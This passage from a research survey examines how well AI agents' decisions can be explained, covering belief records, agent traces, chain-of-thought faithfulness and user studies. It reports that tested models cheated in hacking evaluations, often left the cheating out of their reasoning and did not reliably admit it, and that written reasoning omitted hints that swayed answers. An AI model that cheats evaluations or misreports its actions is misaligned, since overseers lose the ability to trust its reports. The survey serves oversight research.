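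Here *v* is the strength of the belief, *u* its uncertainty, *e* the evidence for it, *s* the reliability of the source, and *r* how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation. The robot's entry for the lift might have a strength of 0.9, cite the 08:10 maintenance message as evidence and rate the feed as reliable. If someone then sent an anonymous message insisting that the lift was fine and the robot must hurry, a check that Li and colleagues call a cognitive firewall should block the change, because the message applies pressure and offers no evidence. The design also takes into account whether sources are independent, so five robots repeating the same maintenance message count as one piece of evidence that the lift is broken.

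In a prototype test on 1,013 cases involving deception with images and text, a language-model judge rated 68% of the unprotected model's responses unsafe. The firewall reduced this to 8% and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In a second test, with 400 attacks on agents that use tools, unprotected agents chose the attacker's tool 6.5% of the time, and none of the attacks got past the firewall. Both tests measured safety, not whether anyone could explain the agents' decisions better.

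The records should help developers trace where a belief came from. If the robot wrongly believes that the lift is broken, a developer could find the message that changed the entry and see why the firewall let it through. It is less clear that the records would explain choices. While gpt-oss-20b was reasoning about the grid, its preferred move changed 682 times at points where Okcu and colleagues had also asked about its beliefs. At least one of its six reports about the current state went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of those cases. A log of corrected beliefs would have left nearly all of the changes unexplained. Li and colleagues also discuss the objections that an extra layer adds complexity without a clear gain, and that forcing everything through written beliefs may make an agent brittle and let errors build up.

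### What agent traces leave out

A trace of a language-model agent may include documents, tool results, memories and messages from other agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording and connecting such material. It distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it, much as Miller distinguishes explanation from justification. For example, a false memory that the lift always jams on Tuesdays can lead the robot to take the corridor, but it doesn't support that choice.

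The survey's catalogue of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems, has 25 entries. None covers the whole chain from evidence through tool calls and memory to the final action. Citation tests check whether a source supports a claim, but not how the agent obtained the source. The two memory tests check whether agents remember things, but not where a memory came from or which action it led to. The survey selected works by following citations from 15 starting points and relies on its own ratings, so a suitable benchmark may exist outside its set. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues) also finds large gaps in methods for interpreting memory, tool use and groups of agents.

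There is no agreed way to measure how complete a trace is. The survey suggests a counterfactual replay for each item that a step might depend on, but it allows only one replay per item, which is far too few for a language model. Annotators may also disagree about what a step depended on. If the robot planned to check the lift and then turn left, and it did both, one annotator will trace the turn to the sensor reading and another to the plan.

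A more modest test is whether the agent had good enough evidence when it acted. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a program that checks an agent's log to see whether the agent had established what the task required before taking a consequential step. Some agents retrieved relevant information but acted without the decisive piece. The program doesn't examine the model's reasoning, so it can detect an unsupported action but can't explain why the agent took it.

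### Whether chain of thought explains a decision

The best argument for trusting chain of thought comes from how language models are built. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information passes up through a fixed stack of layers as the model produces each word. On the way up it can also move to later words, but it can return to lower layers only through a word the model has written. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through the text. If a model has 80 layers and a problem needs 200 operations, each depending on the one before, the model can't finish without writing something down and reading it back.

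They distinguish between a model that needs to think out loud in this way and one that merely tends to. A model might need written steps to work out the quickest order for a dozen deliveries, but it almost certainly doesn't need them to avoid a lift that the prompt describes as broken, since it can make that connection in a single pass. Much of what a researcher wants to know about an agent concerns such short inferences, and the argument doesn't guarantee that the model will write them down.

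Even for hard problems, only some of a model's reasoning is sure to appear in the text. The rest may happen elsewhere, and people may not understand the part that is written down. Korbak and colleagues think that models write readable reasoning mainly because they learned from human language, and that further training could make it less readable. They also warn about designs, such as recurrent depth, that would let a model reason at length without words. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

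Plenty of evidence shows that written reasons can omit real causes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 hint tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually left out the hint it had used, and DeepSeek-R1 did only somewhat better, acknowledging the hint about 39% of the time. In one case, the prompt for a trigonometry problem hinted that the answer was 4, and the model invented arithmetic that led to 4. The paper also describes a model that miscalculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. Following its written steps would have produced a different answer.

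They propose testing written reasons counterfactually too, by replacing a reason with its opposite and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Few researchers seem to check this. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought treated it as a way of making a model interpretable.

Newer models acknowledge hints more often, but the rate depends on the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models' average acknowledgement rates ranged from about 40% to 75%. Across the models, acknowledgement averaged 34% for hints that pressed the model to be consistent and 74% for hints about how a grader would mark the answer. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, acknowledged 96% of the hints about grading but only 24% of those that appealed to its tendency to please the user. A single percentage for the faithfulness of a model's reasoning would hide these differences.

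The written reasoning left out the hint that changed the answer, so someone who read only the reasoning would wrongly expect the same answer without the hint. This omission matters even though a page of text can't list everything that happens in a network, and leaving something out is different from lying.

### Changing the text and watching the action

Researchers can also alter the reasoning and see what the agent does. Okcu and colleagues took the prompt for one position in the grid and attached reasoning that the model had written about another position, where it had chosen a different move. They did this 396 times at each of three points in the reasoning. Although the correct map was in the prompt throughout, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the attached reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move.

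Single sentences had a large effect too. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. If the probability was 0.95 or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. So the text affected which move the model chose, at least for this model in this task. Edits to the network's internal activity mostly failed to produce the intended move, though other edits might have worked.

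Okcu and colleagues tracked the model's preference between moves by interrupting its reasoning at many points and forcing an immediate choice. In the median case, the preference stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, they could also identify the point where the text committed to a move. The preference had settled before that point in all but one of these decisions, typically by more than 500 tokens (words or parts of words). An explanation that quotes the sentence where the text commits to a move is therefore likely to quote something the model wrote after its preference had settled.

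These results fit together if the earlier text helps to form the choice and the later text mostly elaborates on it, though text added at that stage can still change the choice. The added sentences are limited evidence, however, because "The correct move is left" is closer to an order than to a reason. When a model follows it, this shows that text can control the action, but the reasons a model normally writes may have much less effect.

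*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 choices between two actions in simulated household tasks. For each choice, the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The original model followed the argument 82% of the time, while a version trained to judge actions critically followed it 28% of the time. That version did somewhat worse when it wasn't allowed to reason, so it was still making some use of its own text. The trained model is clearly the better agent, but its actions are harder to explain from its text because it can read an argument for one action and take the other.

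### Asking the agent afterwards

An investigator might ask an agent what it did and why. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported what happens when the agent being asked has broken the rules. The tests were hacking exercises in which models look for a hidden sequence of characters within each task's limits. Another language model reviewed the records for actions outside those limits, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the test software. Every model that AISI tested for this tried to cheat at least some of the time.

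When the investigators asked about the cheating afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often admitted the action but said it was allowed. An investigator who relied on their answers would have missed much of the cheating.

Reading the chain of thought was not enough either. Models often cheated without writing anything about it. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model considered in writing whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. This resembles the earlier example of the wall in the grid, but with more at stake. It also resembles the October 2026 replays, where clarifications changed what Mythos 5 said about its target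 but did not stop the attack.

AISI doesn't conclude that self-reports and reasoning are worthless. An admission can direct an investigator to the right part of a log. But when a model answers a question about an earlier action, it produces new text, which needs checking against the record just as the original reasoning did.

### What explicit structure costs

Going back to agents like the lift-checking robot would let anyone look up an agent's reasons, but someone would have to write those reasons first. The robot can deal with a broken lift because a programmer thought of it. If it finds a wedding party in the corridor, it has no rule to apply, whereas a language model will probably come up with something sensible. The most capable agents are language models because so much of the work that people want done involves situations no programmer has anticipated.

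Developers can combine the two. In the poker study, a program could take Haiku's estimates, apply the written rule and play the result. The 218 rule violations would disappear, and "equity of 0.42 was above the threshold of 0.217" would be a faithful explanation of the raise. The estimates would still come from the network, and a wrong one would still lead to a wrong action. The program also could not account for several opponents, which was Haiku's stated reason for holding back. The rule is crude, and a good player would sometimes be right to break it.

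Another combination leaves the choice to the model and checks only certain actions. The robot's `drive_to` tool could refuse any route through the lift while `lift_broken` is true. If the model chose a route through the lift and the tool refused it, the `lift_broken` entry would be the reason the robot didn't take the lift, and a researcher could confirm this by changing the entry. If the model chose the corridor from the start, the check would have no effect on that choice, and the reason for it would still be somewhere in the network.

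Such checks make most sense where a mistake would be serious and a programmer can state the conditions in advance, as with a payment, a deletion or a lift that might trap someone. Extending them to every decision would gradually recreate the lift-checking robot and its limits. Auditing each belief with more language-model calls avoids this but is slower, and Yuan and colleagues concede that it may be unnecessary for simple tasks. For most of what a language-model agent does, a researcher will have only the written record and whatever experiments they can run on it.

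## What people learn from agents' explanations

People may misread or ignore an explanation that correctly identifies the cause of a decision, or draw the wrong conclusion from it about the next decision. Only experiments with people can show how often this happens. Experiments on BDI agents have mostly measured which explanations people like and how much they trust the agent afterwards. Fewer experiments, mostly on other kinds of agent, have measured whether people can predict what the agent will do or find what is wrong with it.

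### Which reasons readers prefer

In 2010, Harbers and colleagues had 20 participants compare types of BDI explanation. The results sometimes depended on the scenario, but participants hardly ever preferred explanations that explained an action by the later action it made possible.

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, had people imagine a phone assistant called SAM that buys its owner a bus ticket home without asking. The owner usually walks or cycles, so the purchase is a surprise. SAM's longest explanation contains four kinds of element:

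- beliefs: no bicycle was available, but money was;
- a valuing: the bus was the quickest way home, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the owner;
- a link: SAM had to buy a ticket so that the owner could take the bus;
- a desire: SAM wanted the owner to be able to catch the bus.

Each participant read five versions in random order, rated them and ranked them:

| Version | Place in the ranking |
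|---|---|
| Beliefs and valuing | First |
| All four elements | Joint second |
| Valuing only | Joint second |
| Beliefs only | Joint last |
| Beliefs and desire | Joint last |

A statistical model of the rankings estimated each element's effect separately. Including the valuing multiplied the odds that a reader would prefer a version by about 11, while beliefs multiplied them by 2.3 and the desire by 1.7. The link cut the odds by 69%, but only the longest version contained it, so readers may have disliked the length rather than the link.

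The valuing probably did so well because an owner who usually walks wants to know why SAM chose the bus, and only the valuing gives a reason for preferring it. It also gives more information than the bare preferences that the tree algorithm infers from rejected options, such as "I preferred the bus to walking." That wording might have been much less popular, but no version used it.

Winikoff and Sidorenko also conclude that explanations with a single factor, which several earlier researchers had used, are too short. They base this on readers' preference for explanations that combined beliefs with a valuing over those that gave only beliefs or only a valuing. This evidence is fairly indirect, because no explanation in the study consisted of one belief or one desire.

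SAM was also imaginary. No program had weighed the bus against walking, so none of the five explanations could be faithful or unfaithful. The rankings help someone decide what an explanation should contain, provided the agent really has a preference to report.

### Contrastive answers, full answers and none

The contrastive algorithm described earlier shortens an answer by removing whatever the action and its foil have in common. To test whether this helps readers, Winikoff recruited English-speaking adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive explanations and a third none. Software generated the explanations from a goal-plan tree, and a person rewrote them in ordinary English.

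Of the 161 people who responded, 30 failed at least one of two attention checks, for example by agreeing that the system could hypnotise mice with its eyes. Winikoff removed another 27 because their answers to a short question about trust did not match their answers to a longer set. That left 104 people, 38 of whom had never programmed, with about 35 in each group.

At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios:

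| What the agent did | Reason in the contrastive answer | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| Mixed them by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | It was not at the station | Full |
| Gave supplies to a rescuer | It was with the rescuer, holding supplies not yet delivered | No clear preference |
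| Flew towards the supply depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | No clear preference |

Length can't account for this pattern, because readers strongly favored a single-factor explanation when the robot had no mixer but strongly favored the alternative when it had a spatula. Winikoff suggests that the foil was wrong in the spatula case. The algorithm explained why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it left out the fact that the first side was ready. Readers who were wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment needed that fact.

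The charging station example looks like a clearer case of the same problem. The drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew off to charge because its battery was low. The contrastive explanation gave the reason it flew to the station instead of charging on the spot, which hardly anyone would have asked about, and so omitted the low battery. An interface could avoid this by letting readers choose which alternative the explanation addresses, as Winikoff recommends.

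Each group also rated its trust in the two systems on a five-point scale. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

In the paper, contrastive explanations did better than full ones by a statistically significant margin for both systems, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. The paper swaps the two systems' medians for full explanations between its comparison with contrastive explanations and its comparison with no explanation. Full explanations have the lowest median for both systems in either order.

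Participants also judged whether the system had done what it should. Those who read contrastive explanations were more likely than those who read full ones to approve of the robot taking the ingredients and mixing by hand. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who read full explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. The judgments of people who read contrastive explanations did not differ significantly from those of people who read none in any scenario.

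The two groups that received explanations rated their quality and level of detail about equally. Their ratings of their own understanding differed in only one of the six scenarios (*p* = 0.04). Six independent tests at the 5% threshold have about a 26% chance of producing at least one such result by luck, so this is very weak evidence that contrastive answers improved even the feeling of understanding.

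### Why the full explanations did badly

Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce trust. That is plausible, since the full answer about the cupboard would sound odd from a person too: the robot has not collected the ingredients, has not collected everything it needs, and wants to collect everything it needs.

Another problem with the full explanations is that, in the last two drone scenarios, they include a line about a task to guide the first responder, although the drone has agreed to deliver supplies. The contrastive answers omit that line. Some readers of the full explanations may have trusted the drone less because it seemed confused about its job. Correcting the line and repeating the comparison would show how much of the difference in trust came from length.

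In four of the six scenarios, the contrastive answer never mentions the foil, so readers saw only a shorter explanation. A fourth group could have read answers of the same length with factors chosen at random from the full explanation. If those answers had raised trust just as much, brevity rather than the algorithm's choice of factors would explain the increase.

None of the explanations, full or contrastive, contains a valuing, although valuings had made by far the biggest difference in the study of SAM. The finding that explanations brought no clear benefit may therefore apply only to explanations made of beliefs and goals, and it is too early to conclude that robots should not explain their decisions.

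According to Winikoff, Amitai and colleagues found a similar gap between the explanations people prefer and those that help them in another setting. Kaptein and colleagues found that explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendation. In a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary answers to "why?", but they did help people assign accountability for a collision or near miss. The accountability result is more useful to an investigator than a preference because it shows what people did with the explanation.

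### Trust in an agent that always acts well

All six actions in Winikoff's scenarios were sensible, so more trust was the better outcome. But a good explanation should also reduce trust when the agent has made a mistake, and a study in which the agent makes no mistakes can't show whether explanations do this.

Suppose that researchers compare two styles of explanation and count how often readers accept the agent's decisions:

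| Style | Accept a correct decision | Accept a faulty decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% |
| B | 75% | 20% |

If the agent always acts well, A appears better. If half its decisions are faulty, readers of A judge (90 + 15)/2, or 52.5%, of them correctly, barely better than chance, while readers of B judge 77.5% correctly. The useful quantity is the difference between the two columns, and the published ratings cover only the first.

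In a study like this, participants would probably trust the old-map robot, call its explanation satisfying and report that they understood its decision, even though they would all be wrong about why it took the corridor.

For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan and colleagues recorded people explaining their moves as they played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. They trained a neural network on the recordings and used it to write explanations for the moves of a separate game-playing agent. These explanations described how a person might have justified a move, not how the agent had chosen it. Readers rated them on qualities such as how understandable they were and how well they justified the move, and preferred them to explanations picked at random from the recordings. The ratings show that machine-written explanations can sound convincing,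 but not that they are true, because the method wasn't designed to make them so.

Ratings also depend on what people think before they see the agent. In Winikoff's study, general trust in technology correlated with trust in the pancake robot at 0.52 and with trust in the drone at 0.38. For SAM the correlation was 0.46. Random assignment to groups helps keep these attitudes from distorting the comparison between explanations, but a high score still reflects the reader's existing attitudes as well as the agent. The question about SAM was also leading, since it asked people whether they trusted SAM *because* it could give a relevant explanation.

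Self-ratings of understanding have similar problems. Winikoff had readers rate the statement "I understand how the autonomous system made this decision". The item follows Buçinca and colleagues, who caution in their paper's title that subjective measures can be misleading when evaluating explainable AI. A reader who fully understood the old-map robot's sentence would agree with the statement, and so would one who had read the planner's code.

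### Watching language-model agents at work

Language-model agents often show users a written trace as they work. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers who regularly use agents. Ten often watched an agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. This sometimes worked, and one of them stopped an agent after noticing that it was looking in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the traces illegible, and one person with no technical background said, "I basically trust it."

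Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a side chat in which a second language model reads the agent's trace and output. This model lists decisions the user never specified, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs, and gives the evidence for each. It also suggests ideas to explore. Sixteen people each completed one task with Sidecar and one without, either making short videos or building small web applications.

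People spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. With Sidecar, they felt more involved in the agent's work (median 5 out of 7, against 3.5 without it) but also found the work more mentally demanding (5 against 2.5). Six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building early enough to change course. Without Sidecar, that participant had understood what the agent was doing only when the finished interface appeared.

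This benefit to someone supervising an agent goes beyond a good rating. But to catch an unwanted decision, the supervisor needs to know what the agent decided, not why. The second model could describe the formula accurately from the code without any information about how the first model chose it. The participants also chose their own directions in open-ended tasks, so Pu and colleagues had no list of errors they could use to count the ones people missed.

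Other studies suggest that people often miss defects in agents' work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw an AI agent's work on code, some of which contained defects that produced no error message. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Some produced useful evidence but misread it. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially, so a survey of their confidence would not have distinguished the tasks where oversight worked from those where it failed.

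Reviewing what an agent has done does not necessarily help people predict what it will do. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often tried to understand an agent by examining its work during or after a task, but they could not always anticipate or verify its actions. Wordy reasoning traces can even impair people's performance and leave them poor judges of how well they are doing, according to work by Fernandes and colleagues that Pu and colleagues cite.

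### Predicting an agent's next move

Langley and colleagues proposed in 2017 that researchers measure how well people predict an agent after questioning it. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this kind on a learned agent. They built a simple strategy game and had 124 people with no training in AI follow an agent through 14 decisions. Participants predicted each decision before seeing it and could choose any action open to the agent, so lucky guesses were less likely than with a short multiple-choice list.

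The experiment had four groups. One saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the scene that most affected the agent's estimates. Another saw bars that split the agent's expected future score into types of reward. A third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. The bars come from the agent's own calculation:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ_c *Q*_c(*s*, *a*)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total score the agent expects after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and each *Q*_c is the part that comes from one type of reward, such as damage to enemies. The agent takes the action with the highest total. If it expects 50 points for damaging enemies and −30 for damage to allies from one attack, and 25 and −10 from another, it will choose the first, which totals 20 rather than 15. The totals are enough to show which attack the agent prefers, but the bars also show that it accepts more damage to its own side in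 return for doing more to the enemy.

Only the group given both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group given neither. Its members also reported a disproportionately heavy mental load, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group. The same explanation could therefore improve people's general account of an agent but worsen their prediction of a particular decision, which a single rating of understanding would not have shown.

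The bars show what the agent expected from each action, but not why. They are still more directly tied to the decision than a Frogger rationale, because the agent adds up the same numbers to choose an action.

### Finding faults that someone planted

Researchers and developers often need to find what is wrong with an agent. *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (Dodge, 2022) treats this as one task of an assessor, who might be an auditor, a developer or an end user with a lot at stake. It is also meant to help researchers who design explanations and need to know whether those explanations succeed.

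In one experiment, participants looked for ten known bugs in an agent that played a tug-of-war strategy game. One group followed a review process adapted from US Army debriefings, answering a fixed series of questions about what happened, what was good, bad or interesting about it, why it happened and what they would change. The other group did not follow this process. These were the averages:

| | With the review process | Without it |
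|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a real bug | 18% | 12% |

The process nearly tripled the number of bugs people found. A larger share of their reports was also correct, so the gain did not come only from reporting more. But people who used the process still missed more than three quarters of the bugs, and most of their reports were wrong. The comparison tests a way of reading an explanation, not the explanation itself. It suggests that researchers who give people an explanation without instructions may underestimate how much it can help.

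Dodge also has a method for making agents of different quality. The experimenter takes a trained network that plays a game like noughts and crosses on a bigger board, and adds random noise to the weights in one of its layers. More noise generally makes a worse player. A large tournament establishes the true order of these "mutant" agents, and participants then try to rank them with the help of one or more explanations.

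An explanation's resolution can be measured by how small a difference between agents it lets readers detect. If readers can tell two agents apart only when one is much worse, the resolution is low. Dodge compared each combination of explanations on how accurately participants ranked the agents and on how much they liked the combination, so researchers can see whether the combinations participants liked also helped them rank the agents accurately.

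Ranking is a limited test of understanding, because a person can sometimes rank players by watching who wins. Locating an error and identifying its cause requires more understanding. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a small experiment in which 20 people with experience of coding agents answered multiple-choice questions about ten recorded runs. The questions were about what the agent did, where it went wrong or the root cause. Participants saw each run either in the ordinary display of OpenCode, a coding agent, or in a visual display called VibeTrace. The results favoured VibeTrace for both speed and effectiveness, though only some of the ten questions were about causes.

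*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) measures how well readers detect errors separately from how much they rely on the reasoning. It inserts errors into some written reasoning and leaves the rest intact. Readers judge whether there is an error and identify the faulty step, and each answer is scored against the known location. They also rate how far they would rely on the reasoning, whether they would check it first and how easy it was to understand. This would make it easy to spot an explanation that raises reliance without improving detection. However, the errors are planted in the text rather than in the agent, so a reader could find all of them even if the chain of thought had no effect on the agent's decision.

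### A test for the researcher who has to explain a decision

Winikoff and colleagues' studies of BDI explanations did not test whether researchers or developers could predict an agent's next choice or find a fault inside it. The study of VISTA's simulated pilots included mistakes for professionals to find, but it was too small and too loosely controlled to be conclusive. A better test could combine parts of existing studies.

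The experimenter would start with several agents whose faults are known. One robot might have a planner that never reads its belief about the lift, another might have a preference that comes only from the order of its rules, and a third might have a limit that is off by one. Other agents would have no fault, so that readers who report problems everywhere lose marks. The recorded runs should look normal, because readers could spot an obvious failure, such as a robot driving into a wall, without any explanation.

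Developers and researchers would then be assigned at random to one of three conditions:

| Condition | What readers receive |
|---|---|
| Log only | The agent's log |
| Real explanation | The same log and the explanation under test |
| Decoy | The same log and a plausible but false explanation of equal length |

If the explanation helps, its readers should do better than those who have only the log. If a decoy, or false explanation, helps just as much, the benefit probably comes from something else, such as spending longer on the problem. If the decoy makes readers do worse, they are relying on the content of explanations, which makes faithfulness more important.

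Each reader would predict what the agent does in situations that the log doesn't cover and where common sense is not enough. A repaired lift would be a good test, because the obvious prediction is right for the lift-checking robot and wrong for the old-map robot. With equal numbers of both, a reader who always makes the obvious prediction scores 50%, and a reader has to work out which robot is which to do better.

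Readers should also state how sure they are. A simple score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives the lift a 90% chance scores 0.81 if the robot takes the corridor, while someone who says 50% scores 0.25. The score therefore penalises confident mistakes like those people made when overseeing coding agents. After the predictions, readers would name the faulty component and propose a change, which the experimenter could make and test. Time matters as well, since a developer with a free week could probably find the fault without any explanation.

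Such a test needs about 90 independent predictions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct predictions from 50% to 70%. Ten predictions from each of nine people would not be enough, because one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together. The test should also include different faults, or the result may apply only to robots with old maps.

The same design would work for a language-model agent with two changes. The experimenter can't directly read the cause of a decision, so the planted fault should be in a part of the system that people control, such as a tool that returns yesterday's maintenance report. And because the model's choice may vary each time, readers would predict how often it takes the lift in, for example, 100 replays. A reader who predicts 80 when the model takes it 30 times has not understood the agent, even if they found the explanation satisfying.
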